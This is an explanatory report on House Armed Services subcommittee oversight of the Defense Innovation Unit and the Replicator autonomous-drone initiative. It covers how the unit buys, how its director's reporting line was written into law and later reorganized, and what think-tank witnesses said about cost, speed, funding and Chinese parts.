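# House Armed Services oversight of the Defense Innovation Unit and the Replicator drone initiative

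## The subcommittee, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Replicator plan

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is a Pentagon office, founded in 2015, that brings commercial technology into military use. In August 2023 the Defense Department gave DIU a leading part in Replicator, a plan to get thousands of cheap autonomous systems to US forces within two years. By the end of the two years the department had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defense official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025). Replicator then passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under US Special Operations Command.

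The House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (CITI) did much of the House's questioning about DIU and Replicator. Its leaders already believed that the Defense Department should adopt commercial technology faster, and they largely shared the aims of both the office and the program.

### What CITI can do

The House Armed Services Committee writes the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy, and divides the work among seven subcommittees. CITI became the seventh in 2021, under a slightly different name with the same initials, according to the committee Democrats' *Smith, Langevin Announce New Subcommittee for the 117th Congress*.

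The House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026), which cover the Congress of 2025–26, give CITI jurisdiction over artificial intelligence, cyber forces and operations, information technology, software acquisition and the electromagnetic spectrum. CITI also oversees science and technology, including defense-wide accounts for research, development and testing, apart from missile defense. DIU falls under CITI because it draws its money from such accounts. But the full committee keeps jurisdiction over the Defense Department's organization and acquisition policy. Read literally, the rules let CITI examine what DIU builds and spends, but leave the question of whom DIU's director answers to with the full committee.

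CITI can hold hearings, take evidence and report to the full committee. It can also vote to close a hearing when open testimony would endanger national security, which is useful for overseeing a program as secretive as Replicator.

The CITI subcommittee proposes legislation through its mark, a set of draft NDAA sections with recommended funding levels. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the usual process. After the president sends Congress a budget request, the subcommittee's chair drafts the mark, and the members amend it and vote. The mark then goes to the full committee, where it joins a separate mark from the full committee's chair, which covers matters such as the department's organization. After the House passes a bill, the House and Senate have to agree on a single text. A provision that CITI drafts can be changed or removed in the full committee,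 on the House floor or in negotiations with the Senate.

Congress can use the same process to demand information, by writing a reporting requirement into the NDAA or by directing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, to investigate. Not all such requests come from CITI. GAO wrote *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a long outside review of the unit, in response to a request in a Senate Armed Services Committee report and another, about one component of DIU, in a House-Senate conference report.

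CITI cannot provide money, because the NDAA only authorizes spending and a separate appropriation has to supply it. DIU's reported research and development funding rose from $185 million in fiscal year 2023 to $983 million in fiscal year 2024. About $589 million of the 2024 total was money for fielding that the department had not requested, and Congress created a new budget line for it. CITI could argue for an increase like that, but the appropriators decided whether to fund it.

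Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, became CITI's chairman at the start of 2023. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, became ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Gallagher raised three questions at their first hearing that February, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Future of War* (2023). One was about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another was about recruiting and equipping cyber forces. The other bore directly on DIU. It was about which technologies would matter most in a future war and what kept the department from adopting them quickly, "particularly commercial technologies."

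Gallagher resigned from the House in April 2024. Mike Rogers, the full committee's chairman, gave the subcommittee chairmanship to Don Bacon of Nebraska, Inside Defense reported. Bacon kept it in the new Congress of 2025, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Rogers Welcomes Members to HASC for 119th Congress*. Khanna stayed on as ranking member and thanked "Chairman Bacon" in his opening statement for a hearing on the department's information technology (Khanna, 2025, *Ranking Member Ro Khanna Opening Statement*).

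More change is coming because Democrats won the House in November 2026. Adam Smith, the full committee's senior Democrat, is trying to regain its chairmanship (Sampson, 2026, *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair*). He also wants to bring back a separate subcommittee for oversight and investigations (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2026, *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress*).

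### How DIU buys, and why its prototypes stall

Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up DIU in Mountain View, California, in April 2015 because the innovations the military needed were increasingly coming from commercial companies. At first, the unit mainly built connections between the military and these companies. After a relaunch in May 2016, it also had its own purchasing method, the commercial solutions opening.

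The process begins when a military partner brings DIU a need instead of a detailed specification. DIU's staff check that a commercial market exists for it and post a short, broadly worded problem statement. Companies have about ten days to respond, typically with no more than five pages or 15 slides. DIU invites the promising companies to pitch, asks the best of those for a proposal, and negotiates. For a project to link government and commercial satellite networks, DIU received 132 proposals and had signed nine agreements by the end of September 2023.

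Each agreement is an "other transaction", a flexible contract that is generally exempt from federal procurement regulations. A start-up can sign one without, for example, installing the special cost accounting system that ordinary defense contracts may require. The prototype should take one to two years, and then a military service or another customer inside the department decides whether to buy. If DIU awarded the prototype competitively and the prototype works, the department can give the same company a production contract without a second competition.

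DIU's goal was to make an award within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. GAO found that 85% of its awards from fiscal years 2016 through 2023 took longer than 90 days, and that the average award took about 172 days. DIU's partners provided more than 90% of the money committed to its prototypes, so DIU depended on the services well before anyone raised the question of production.

Doug Beck, who became DIU's director in May 2023, presented the unit's record to the full committee, not to CITI, on February 15, 2024. Beck (2024) reported in *Outpacing China* that DIU had awarded 450 prototype contracts, worth $1.7 billion, to 390 vendors between June 2016 and September 2023. Sixty-two prototypes had led to follow-on awards, and Beck put the transition rate at 51%.

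Sixty-two out of 450 is about 14%. The 51% is a share of a different total, which GAO's report defines as projects with at least one completed prototype. A single project can have several agreements under it, and some of the 450 were still running in 2023. The 51% is a fair measure of how often a finished project leads to a further contract, but not of the chances of a company that has just signed with DIU. The $5.5 billion that Beck quoted for the follow-on awards is their combined ceiling, not the amount spent.

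DIU officials told GAO that a success rate of about half reflected a reasonable level of risk. GAO objected that DIU had set a target for transitions in some years but not in others, which left no consistent standard for judging the figure of 62. A follow-on award can also still be far from mass production.

The gap between a working prototype and a large order is one of the gaps that defense officials call a "valley of death." In his testimony, Beck gave several reasons why projects end there. The department's budget process can add at least two years before a service fully adopts a new system. Prototypes usually run on short-term research money, but large purchases need procurement money, and a company may have to survive until its customer finds that money. Officials may also prefer an established contractor because it seems safer. In one project, two companies finished prototypes of a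 small underwater drone for the Navy in 2019. One got a production contract in 2023, and at the end of that fiscal year the other was eligible for one but had not received it.

In August 2023, DIU acknowledged the limited effect of its work so far, partly because it was badly placed to fix the department's problems with scale. Under its new plan, DIU 3.0, it would concentrate on the military's most serious gaps, and Beck told the committee that DIU would not work on anything unless a service had agreed that it wanted the result. By then the director reported directly to the Secretary of Defense, an arrangement that Congress wrote into law in December 2023.

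Beck resigned in August 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*). A January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary then made DIU one of six "execution organizations" in a wider reshuffle (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *The Defense Innovation Ecosystem*). Travis Metz has led the unit since October 2026, when Owen West took a leave of absence from the job (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*).

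### What Hicks announced

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks unveiled Replicator at an industry conference on August 28, 2023. The department planned to field multiple thousands of attritable autonomous systems, meaning uncrewed systems cheap enough that commanders can accept losing many, within 18 to 24 months. They would operate in several domains, with air, land, sea and space all candidates. The purpose was to offset what Hicks called China's biggest advantage, "which is mass. More ships. More missiles" (Defense Daily, *DoD Aims To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Systems In Next 18-24 Months*, 2023).

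CITI had heard much the same idea six months earlier. At the February hearing Christian Brose, chief strategy officer of the weapons company Anduril, argued that the United States relied on small numbers of large, expensive ships and aircraft that China had learned how to attack. He said that nothing that Congress decided could produce many more of them within a few years, but that it could produce large quantities of smaller, cheaper and more autonomous weapons. Anduril makes such weapons, and the department later picked at least two of its drones for Replicator. Brose was therefore an interested witness, though his point about how long ships take to build doesn't depend on his role at Anduril.

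Part of the case for Replicator is that combat power spread over many cheap systems is harder to find and destroy than the same power in a few expensive ones. The war in Ukraine was the department's main example. Observers estimated that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 low-cost systems a month against a larger Russian force.

The other part is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what a defender spends on destroying a weapon with what the weapon cost its owner. In a hypothetical case where a drone costs $100,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $1 million, each interception costs the defender ten times what it costs the attacker, or twenty times if the defender fires two missiles to be sure. If the defender holds fire, the drones get through. In a long enough fight, the defender may run out of missiles while the attacker can still afford to lose drones.

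This works only while the countermeasure costs more than the drone. A gun or radio jammer that stops drones for a few hundred dollars apiece would reverse the result. Distance is also a problem, because the Pacific is wide and longer-range drones cost more. If a cheap drone needs a ship or large aircraft to carry it within range, the enemy again has an expensive target. The Congressional Research Service lists range and bad weather among the doubts about whether Replicator's systems would suit a Pacific war. Department officials presented the drones as a supplement to aircraft carriers and other costly systems, not a replacement. US forces can also face drones that cost less than the weapons used to stop them. In September 2024 the department announced Replicator 2, an effort to counter small drones, and the original effort became Replicator 1.

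### Who decided what

Replicator was also an attempt to get a large order across the valley of death by putting in charge the people who could place that order. Its top body was the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which Hicks chaired jointly with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Participants included the civilian heads of the services and the combatant commanders, who direct US forces in each region. Beck was a member of the group, set its agendas and chaired the working group beneath it.

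The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative to Accelerate All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2023) describes how officials chose systems for Replicator. They first worked with Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, to identify missions that attritable systems could perform. They then surveyed the services' existing projects, nominated systems that suited those missions, and used a set of criteria to decide which to speed up first. Where the services had nothing suitable, DIU could look for new suppliers through its usual process. In January 2024, for instance, it asked companies for small uncrewed boats, and by August it had awarded an undisclosed number of agreements. The services, which Beck called the department's "engines of scale," were responsible for large-scale production.

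Accounts differ on who led Replicator. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a DIU-led initiative, and DIU's announcement refers to a team under its leadership. GAO says that the steering group led Replicator and that DIU served as the group's executive secretary. GAO's account fits the structure better, because Beck ran the staff work but Hicks and the service secretaries had far more power to commit a service to a purchase.

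CITI therefore had jurisdiction over only part of the program. It oversaw DIU's research accounts, but under the committee's 2025–26 rules, a munition that the Army bought for Replicator would come under the Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces, and Navy shipbuilding programs come under Seapower and Projection Forces. The Subcommittee on Intelligence and Special Operations oversees special operations forces, whose command took over Replicator in 2025.

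## How the unit's director came to report to the Secretary of Defense

Congress wrote DIU's reporting line into law in December 2023, more than eight months after Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had moved the unit's director closer to the Secretary by memo. CITI drafted the House's first version of the provision, which helped make Austin's change harder for a later Secretary to undo. In January 2026 a later Secretary reorganized DIU, leaving the director's legal rights in place but giving much of the practical control to someone else.

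### Austin's memo

From 2018, DIU's director reported to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the department's chief technology officer, according to GAO. Mike Brown resigned as director in September 2022 for reasons that included a lack of support and "benign neglect", according to Defense One's *Apple VP Named New Director of Defense Innovation Unit* (2023). Brown was complaining about the department's leadership in general, so the reporting line may have been only part of the problem. Partly in response, the chief technology officer told members of Congress that the department would try to give DIU more money and support. After Brown left, the unit had an acting director until May 2023.

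Austin's memo of April 4, 2023 put DIU, "effective immediately," under the authority, direction and control of the Secretary. On the same day the department named Doug Beck, a vice president at Apple and a captain in the Navy Reserve, as director. Beck had founded the unit's reserve component and led it until 2019. Austin gave him 90 days to assess whether DIU could meet its objectives and to propose a plan with milestones. DIU 3.0 followed in August, and a Department of Defense fact sheet (2024) treats the April change as the start of this third phase.

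Austin had the Under Secretary, then Heidi Shyu, continue providing the unit with the same administrative and personnel support. Army Technology's *US Defense Innovation Unit structure altered to encourage private sector* (2023) took this as a sign that the whole realignment was "a futile gesture." That seems too harsh, because the change was meant to give the unit access to the Secretary, not extra help from Shyu's office. However, DIU still relied on her office for administration even though that office no longer controlled it.

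### From the subcommittee's draft to the law

CITI voted unanimously for its fiscal year 2024 mark on June 13, 2023, ten weeks after Austin's memo. In a statement carried by WisPolitics, a Wisconsin news site, Gallagher said one of the mark's main provisions would "codify the elevation of DIU." He also said CITI had spent five months hearing ideas from leaders inside and outside the department. Those ideas may have made members more receptive, but the draft codified the reporting line Austin had already set up.

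According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the draft provision, Section 911 of the mark, would require DIU's director to report directly to the Secretary. The Secretary would also have to evaluate whether DIU was "sufficiently staffed" and, within 180 days of the law's enactment, send Congress a plan for fixing any shortage of people or money. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances FY2024 NDAA* reported that when the mark reached the full committee, Gallagher drew attention to an amendment that would codify DIU.

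The provision became Section 913 of the final NDAA, enacted on December 22, 2023, and most of it is now section 4127 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Congress kept the staffing evaluation and the direct line to the Secretary, and set out the director's position in three clauses:

- The director is a principal staff assistant, a senior official who advises the Secretary directly on an assigned area.
- The director reports to the Secretary "without intervening authority."
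- The director may give the Secretary views on DIU's work without the approval or concurrence of any other official in the department.

The last of these rights matters because a paper meant for the Secretary often needs the agreement of several other Pentagon offices first, and any of them can delay it or weaken it. DIU's director can skip that process, at least when giving an opinion.

The final law also established DIU and gave it 11 responsibilities. Neither this list nor the title of principal staff assistant appears in MeriTalk's account of the draft, and both may have come from later amendments. The list makes DIU the department's principal liaison with start-ups, commercial technology companies and venture capital. DIU must also work with the Joint Staff and the combatant commanders to find military problems that commercial technology might solve, and "coordinate and harmonize" what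 other parts of the department do with commercial technology.

The director can coordinate the services' innovation offices but not command them. DIU can choose projects for those offices, give them money and monitor the work, but only with funds that Congress has made available to DIU. Nothing in the section lets the director make a service buy a finished prototype, the stage at which many of DIU's projects had stalled.

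The law that secured the director's access to the Secretary also requires little regular reporting to Congress. Apart from the one-time staffing evaluation, section 4127 requires only an annual report on research partnerships among universities, companies, nonprofits and government agencies. The section doesn't require DIU to report on its prototypes, on how many of them lead to large orders, or on Replicator.

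A Secretary can cancel a memo, including a predecessor's, by signing another one, but changing section 4127 takes a new law. The Secretary still appoints the director and decides whether a candidate has the "substantial experience in innovation and commercial technology" that the law requires. A Secretary could also ignore the director's advice.

### The companion provision that failed

Section 901 of CITI's mark proposed a second, more ambitious change to the department's structure. It would have renamed Shyu's post the Under Secretary of Defense for Technology Integration and Innovation and shifted its focus toward commercial technology. The Under Secretary would have set policy for and supervised "all elements of the Department" involved in identifying commercial technology and integrating it into the armed forces. Another new duty would have been to promote modular designs with open technical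 standards, so that more companies could compete to supply parts of a system.

Read literally, Sections 901 and 911 conflicted. Identifying commercial technology is DIU's main job, so Section 901 would have put the unit back under the same official Section 911 was removing it from. CITI may have meant the Under Secretary to set policy while DIU carried it out and reported directly to the Secretary. Even then, the Under Secretary and DIU's director would have had many reasons to disagree.

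The new title for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering did not come into use. The section of the U.S. Code that follows DIU's still has the old title, and the department was still using it in January 2026. In the final law, Congress gave DIU the job of coordinating commercial technology across the department.

### What the new status changed

Beck told the full committee in February 2024 that the unit's new position tied its work to the National Defense Strategy and made it a central hub for commercial technology. At the time, he still reported directly to Austin under the memo, because Section 913 didn't take effect until June 2024, 180 days after enactment.

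He also cited two DIU staff placements, one as deputy director and chief technology officer of a new directorate at Indo-Pacific Command and the other as an adviser in the European Command group that assists Ukraine. He wanted similar posts elsewhere "as fast as resources allow." These placements brought DIU closer to the people who would use its technology, but a unit under the Under Secretary could presumably have arranged them too.

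The seats DIU gained on the department's governing bodies are better evidence. According to GAO, the unit joined bodies that deal with management, budgets and requirements (formal statements of what the military needs). Officials on those bodies help decide whether a successful prototype gets a budget, and before 2023 DIU mostly had to persuade them from outside.

DIU also used its new authority to set up the Defense Innovation Community of Entities in December 2023. By October 2024, 32 of the department's more than 100 innovation organizations had taken part. Army officials told GAO that an earlier attempt had broken up, partly because it had no clear leader. The new law dealt with that problem, and officials from several of the services' innovation offices told GAO they accepted DIU as the leader.

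Results came more slowly. The group had four working groups, and the one on recruiting and keeping talent planned to create a shared "certification and badging" program within 6 to 18 months. Nearly three months later, its members were still unsure what the two terms meant.

GAO's audit ran from May 2023 to February 2025, so it covered most of Beck's time as director. Its main finding was that DIU couldn't tell whether it was making progress toward its new goal of filling the military's most serious gaps. DIU had planned to set measurable goals by February 2024 and to have a way to track them by August. In September 2024, officials told GAO they had not set the goals and gave no date for doing so, saying they were concentrating on carrying out the strategy and the budget.

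DIU's performance goals had not been much better under its previous strategy, when only two of the five, time to make an award and time to finish a prototype, had both a numerical target and a deadline. The award data that GAO analyzed end in September 2023, less than six months after Austin's memo, so they can't show whether reporting to the Secretary made DIU any faster. There was no agreed measure for the larger question of military effect.

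The Defense Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations. In May 2025 DIU reported that it was forming a working group on metrics and would include targets in its annual assessment for fiscal year 2026. In December 2025 GAO still listed all six as open. The department had sent no update on the recommendation to align the goals of two smaller organizations inside DIU with DIU's own.

DIU officials told GAO that they also lacked the staff to support the new community of innovation offices and were trying to get more positions authorized. GAO's report describes the staffing evaluation that Congress had ordered but gives no findings from it.

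Section 213 of CITI's mark for fiscal year 2025, published by the House Armed Services Committee (2024), would have helped DIU hire new types of staff more quickly. The mark would also have required Beck to run a pilot program for testing technologies that might be useful to the military in the near or medium term, according to DiNardo (2024) in *CITI mark-up assigns DIU to establish testing and evaluation pilot program*. Both proposals would have added to DIU's resources without changing the director's legal position. The final fiscal year 2025 NDAA changed section 4127 only by capitalizing two words in its heading.

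### The law after Beck

After Beck resigned on August 25, 2025, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, became acting director, with Michael Dodd, the incoming assistant secretary for critical technologies, as acting deputy (Association of Defense Communities' *CTO to Lead Defense Innovation Unit* (2025)). This put DIU back under the office that had overseen it before Austin's memo. Section 4127 has no rule about acting directors and doesn't stop the director from holding a second job. DIU's head still formally reported straight to the Secretary, but that gave the unit little independence from the Under Secretary while he was also its acting director.

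Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made broader changes on January 9, 2026, in the Department of War memo *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). (The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Hegseth argued that too many organizations were competing for the same mission and that companies faced a confusing array of entry points. He made the Under Secretary the department's only chief technology officer and put that official in charge of six organizations, including DIU and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new ways to use existing weapons.

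He also abolished the steering group that had led Replicator and the working group under it, which Beck had chaired. A "CTO Action Group" chaired by the Under Secretary replaced both, so DIU's director lost an important role in the department's decisions even though section 4127 hadn't changed.

The table compares the law with Hegseth's memo.

| Subject | Section 4127 | January 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|
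| Access to the Secretary | The director reports directly, "without intervening authority" | The director keeps existing relationships with the Secretary and Deputy Secretary |
| Strategy and budget | No role for the Under Secretary | The Under Secretary supervises strategy alignment, planning and budgeting, "subject to" the director's legal authorities |
| Commercial technology across the department | DIU coordinates other organizations' work | An assistant secretary leads policy on adopting commercial products |
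| Contact with companies | DIU is the principal liaison | DIU is the primary interface |

Hegseth's treatment of the Strategic Capabilities Office shows how much the statute mattered. That office's director had also become a principal staff assistant, through a January 2025 department document, and Hegseth canceled the designation in a single sentence. He kept the DIU director's designation, which Congress had written into law, and made the Under Secretary's supervision of DIU explicitly subject to section 4127. The two offices differ in other ways, but they allow a nearly direct comparison between a designation made by the department and one made by statute.

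It is less clear how much independence the unit kept. MeriTalk described the Under Secretary's role as providing administrative and resource support and keeping the unit's work in line with the department's priorities. The memo itself goes further, giving the Under Secretary "overall supervision" in these matters. The Under Secretary also reviews DIU's strategy and projects every year to check that the unit "earns its place," and has a say in which of its jobs become term-limited.

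The department can argue that none of this breaks the law. The director can still see the Secretary, give an opinion without permission, and cite the "subject to" clause in any dispute. But Congress wrote "without intervening authority," and an official who supervises DIU's planning and budget has considerable authority over it. The memo probably complies with the wording of section 4127, but it weakens the arrangement that CITI set out to protect, because a director who needs the Under Secretary's cooperation on next year's budget will hesitate to go directly to the Secretary.

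Hegseth's changes came close to one part of what CITI had proposed in Section 901. He put the Under Secretary at the head of the department's innovation organizations and, subject to notifying Congress, changed Dodd's post to assistant secretary for commercial technologies. CITI had wanted both a stronger Under Secretary and an independent DIU. By 2026 the Under Secretary had much of the authority CITI had wanted for the post, but DIU's independence depended heavily on how the Under Secretary chose to supervise it.

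Hegseth also wanted to make DIU a field activity, a standing organization that serves the whole department. He said this would protect the unit's speed and focus and give it lasting authorities. The change depended on a certification to Congress under the 2024 defense appropriations act, and he told the Under Secretary to prepare the paperwork. Five days later, the Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced the new status as already established. Hegseth made the Under Secretary's supervision effective when he signed the memo, without waiting for the certification.

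The same announcement named Owen West, a former assistant secretary for special operations, as the next director. West was due to take the oath in the spring, and until then Michael would be both DIU's acting director and its supervisor. West's arrival separated the two jobs again. Metz took over from West in October 2026, becoming the fourth person to lead DIU in about 14 months. Section 4127 sets no fixed term for the director, and Hegseth's memo encourages term limits for the unit's leaders.

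## What witnesses told the subcommittee about Replicator

CITI devoted a hearing to Replicator on October 19, 2023, seven weeks after Hicks announced the program. No one from the Defense Department testified. Breaking Defense reported that Hicks had said the department would be deliberately "cagey" about the details, and CITI was still asking for her to appear. The witnesses were three think-tank analysts: Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

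In the hearing transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024), Gallagher complained that Congress and industry still had no details, but he also said several times that he wanted Replicator to work. Clark congratulated the members and credited the hearing with getting the department to start talking about the program at all. All three witnesses liked the basic idea but doubted that the department's usual way of doing business could deliver it.

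### Whether mass was the right aim

Hicks had presented Replicator as an answer to China's advantage in mass. Clark thought this was the wrong problem to solve. China would be fighting close to home and could field targets more cheaply than US forces could hit them, so the United States would always be catching up in a contest of numbers.

In his written statement, Clark (2023) argued for adaptability instead. Chinese planners study how US forces normally link their sensors, commanders and weapons, and then develop ways to break those links. If the Pentagon ties new drones to the same ships and aircraft, it gets a bigger force that is just as easy to plan against. Drones that commanders can combine in new ways from one week to the next would be harder to plan against.

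This is why Clark saw integration as what the plan lacked. As he understood it, DIU would buy the vehicles and hand them to the services, which would have to make them work together. The services have long done this badly. He wanted the government to own the software interfaces between the drones and the system commanding them. Apple similarly lets outside companies write iPhone apps but sets the terms on which they connect. Clark also supported a Senate proposal to make three existing Pentagon offices responsible for this work.

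He made a related point about requirements using the example of a warehouse. The owner can wait for a robot that finds, picks and packs goods like a person, or buy simple carts, which already exist, to bring the shelves to human workers. By the same logic, the Air Force could use a drone to jam enemy radars now instead of waiting for one that can evade air defenses and drop bombs.

Clark was right that integration would need separate attention. In November 2024, about 15 months into a program meant to take at most 24, DIU announced contracts for software to connect Replicator's systems and let them operate in groups.

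Scharre argued for fielding weapons in large numbers. His written testimony, CNAS's *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), described a "death spiral" in which each generation of ships and aircraft costs more, so the military buys fewer. Ukraine was replacing the many drones it lost with cheap commercial models. Russia's Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone was a real example of the cost-exchange argument behind Replicator. It cost around $100,000, and Ukrainian troops often let it fly because they had too few missiles to waste on it.

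Scharre had some support from industry. A month earlier, at a hearing on September 20, Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, had told CITI that mass would be "the determining quality" (House Armed Services Committee, *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence*, 2024). Schimpf had the same commercial interest as his colleague Brose.

Clark and Scharre both cited Ukraine, but Clark credited its success to clever tactics and coordination, while Scharre credited its ability to keep replacing what it lost. These explanations are fairly compatible, since troops can experiment freely only with drones they can replace. Clark's own plan for defending Taiwan also needed large numbers of uncrewed systems, which would fill the strait and slow an invasion fleet until US missiles could sink it. He objected to treating the number as the goal, which was a reasonable concern because Replicator's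 main public commitment was a number and a deadline.

### Whether the Pentagon could buy that fast

According to Greenwalt's written statement, *DOD's Replicator Program* (2023), a new requirement takes two to three years to win approval under the normal system, and funding takes about three more. Choosing a contractor can take almost two years. The company then needs 18 to 24 months to set up a production line, which would alone use up all the time Hicks had allowed.

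Greenwalt concluded that Replicator would "undoubtedly fail" unless the department took it outside the usual acquisition and budget rules, which it already had the legal tools to do. Under Rapid Acquisition Authority, it could move up to $800 million and notify Congress afterward. It could also use other transactions to get companies under contract quickly and a "middle tier" procedure to bypass much of the requirements process. Congress had created or expanded most of these tools in the 2016 and 2017 NDAAs, but Greenwalt believed officials had undermined them by bringing back the old reviews. He thought ordinary reprogramming was probably too slow to be practical, though the department later got part of Replicator's 2024 money that way.

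Hicks had promised to use only existing money and programs. Greenwalt expected this to distort which drones the services offered. A service might put forward a complicated drone that it had always wanted to develop, even if it was years from production. It might also hide a drone that was ready, for fear that Replicator's managers would reject it and then use the drone's budget to pay for something else.

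He predicted that cheap drones would go through several rounds of prototypes before they made much difference in the Pacific, and that the program's senior supporters would have moved on by then. Hicks left office in January 2025, and Beck resigned that August, three days before the two years ran out.

Scharre was more hopeful. He called Replicator necessary, and a test of whether the Pentagon could buy the right systems in the right quantity at the speed needed to deter China. The Pentagon had moved fast before, for example with armored vehicles that protected troops from mines in Iraq, but each time the Secretary of Defense had to step in personally to bypass the normal process. Major programs took an average of 11 years from formal start to first usable equipment.

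He also expected the department to keep adding features until the drones were no longer cheap. In written answers after the hearing, he said Replicator might produce systems that needed replacing after only a few years, and wrote, "This would be a success." Members of Congress who are used to buying ships that serve for 30 years might find that hard to accept.

Scharre praised DIU for bringing in technology within "weeks and months," though GAO's later findings on the pace of its awards suggest this was too generous. His point that DIU's successes had been small, and that large contracts bring different problems, holds up better. When the department tried to buy $10 billion of cloud computing in a single contract, losing bidders delayed it with protests and lawsuits for three and a half years.

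Clark wrote that there was "little evidence" that the department and its suppliers could field thousands of useful systems in two years, and they ended up fielding hundreds.

### What should pay for the drones

Gallagher's first reaction to Replicator was that the department should "replicate" missiles it already knew it needed, such as the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. Factories were still making some of these missiles at close to the minimum rate. He worried that if Replicator got no new money, the department would fund it by taking money from munitions. He said that if a Secretary of Defense could push only one thing through the bureaucracy in 18 months, it should be long-range missiles.

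The witnesses agreed that the danger was real. Munitions are easy to cut because the department can buy fewer in a given year without canceling a program. The witnesses disagreed about what to do if the money ran short.

| Witness | Position on paying for Replicator |
|---|---|
| Clark | Fund both, but if forced to choose, give up a few missiles to get the drones started |
| Greenwalt | Increase production of existing weapons first, and don't let Replicator crowd them out |
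| Scharre | Protect munitions, and cut ground forces and older short-range combat aircraft |

Clark first told Gallagher that the money for Replicator must not come "from Peter to pay Paul." When Khanna later asked how to set priorities with a limited budget, Clark said that giving up "three or four or five or six additional missiles" might be worth it. The drones would be a hedge against an invasion that he considered unlikely but very dangerous.

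Giving up six missiles would not pay for many drones. At the Orlan-10's price of $100,000, 2,000 drones would cost $200 million. An anti-ship missile of the type Gallagher wanted costs roughly $3 million, so buying the drones would mean giving up more than 60 missiles, and more still if the drones needed the range to cross part of the Pacific. Clark may still have been right that the drones were worth it, but he made the choice sound easier than it was. Scharre's answer avoided cutting munitions, but it meant a fight with the Army and with members of Congress who had older aircraft based in their districts.

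Schimpf had told CITI in September that the two kinds of weapon could complement each other, because drones could find targets for the missiles. He admitted that they would sometimes compete for the same scarce components, and proposed expanding component production. James Taiclet, the chief executive of Lockheed Martin, which makes the anti-ship missile, wanted the government to commit to purchases over five to ten years so that suppliers would invest.

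Gallagher and Greenwalt saw another source of money in appropriations that the department doesn't use in time. Congress appropriates defense money for a fixed period, and whatever the department hasn't committed by the end of that period expires. Expired money stays on the books for five more years to settle old contracts, and then the Treasury cancels whatever is left. Citing Greenwalt's analysis, Gallagher said the department had lost $127 billion in buying power this way over the previous decade, including $11 billion a few weeks before the hearing.

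Greenwalt proposed spending some of this money, before it expired, on weapons that were ready for production. Existing law allowed a version of this through the Defense Modernization Account, which could take up to $1 billion in expiring funds for major programs. Greenwalt suggested using it to modify patrol and transport aircraft to launch drones in large numbers. The department had never used the account because, Greenwalt said, its comptroller refused to put it into effect. Gallagher's bill, the FIRES Act, would have created a similar source of money for munitions, and Greenwalt thought it could also cover any Replicator drones that counted as munitions.

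Reusing lapsed appropriations is attractive because no existing program has to give anything up, but it adds to federal spending, since the government would otherwise never pay that money out. Some of the money also has to stay available for bills on old contracts. Gallagher wanted "sustained, predictable funding" for both missiles and drones, which is hard to get from leftover money because nobody knows how much there will be until the end of the year.

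### Factories and Chinese parts

Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked whether industry was ready to produce on the scale Replicator needed. "I would say not yet," Clark answered. The Pentagon had bought so few uncrewed systems that companies had held off building factories. Greenwalt said secrecy made this worse. The department had good reason to hide its drone choices from China, but its suppliers couldn't prepare for production without knowing them.

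In September, Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, asked what the department needed to do to make Replicator real. Schimpf replied that it should make a few large bets. He said it usually spread money over some 40 projects, none of which got big enough to matter. Richard Jenkins, the chief executive of Saildrone, which makes uncrewed boats, wanted to know the size of the budget. He said his company could build a fleet in a year, but the government tended to deliberate for 8 to 12 months and then ask for immediate delivery.

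Chinese parts were a harder problem. Gallagher cited a trade association's estimate that Chinese companies had more than 90% of the consumer drone market and 92% of the first-responder market. Scharre compared drones to flying smartphones and said that even those assembled in the United States depend on a supply chain that runs through China. Greenwalt suggested, noting the irony, that the government might need to buy foreign parts secretly to get Replicator built.

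The witnesses disagreed about how much the United States could reduce its reliance on Chinese parts. Clark said that batteries would "inevitably" come from China and that the department should work out which other parts carried the most risk. A month earlier, Schimpf had cited batteries as a success, saying that federal subsidies had changed the economics so much that it no longer made sense to produce them abroad. Both could be right, since Clark was talking about what drone makers could buy soon and Schimpf about where companies were investing, but Clark's view was more relevant to a program due to finish by August 2025.

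Khanna said he had been surprised to learn that the department didn't track where all its components came from. He mentioned an NDAA amendment that would require it to find out.

The witnesses also blamed US export controls. Clark said Australian officials hesitated to share the Ghost Bat, a drone Boeing developed in Australia, with the US military. If American engineers modified it, US law might stop Australia from getting the improved version back.

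### Ukraine's speed and the test after one year

Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat and former Marine officer, asked when Replicator would match what Ukraine was already doing. Scharre said it would not on any current timeline. Ukraine was regularly fielding tens of thousands of drones, and Replicator was not intended to field that many.

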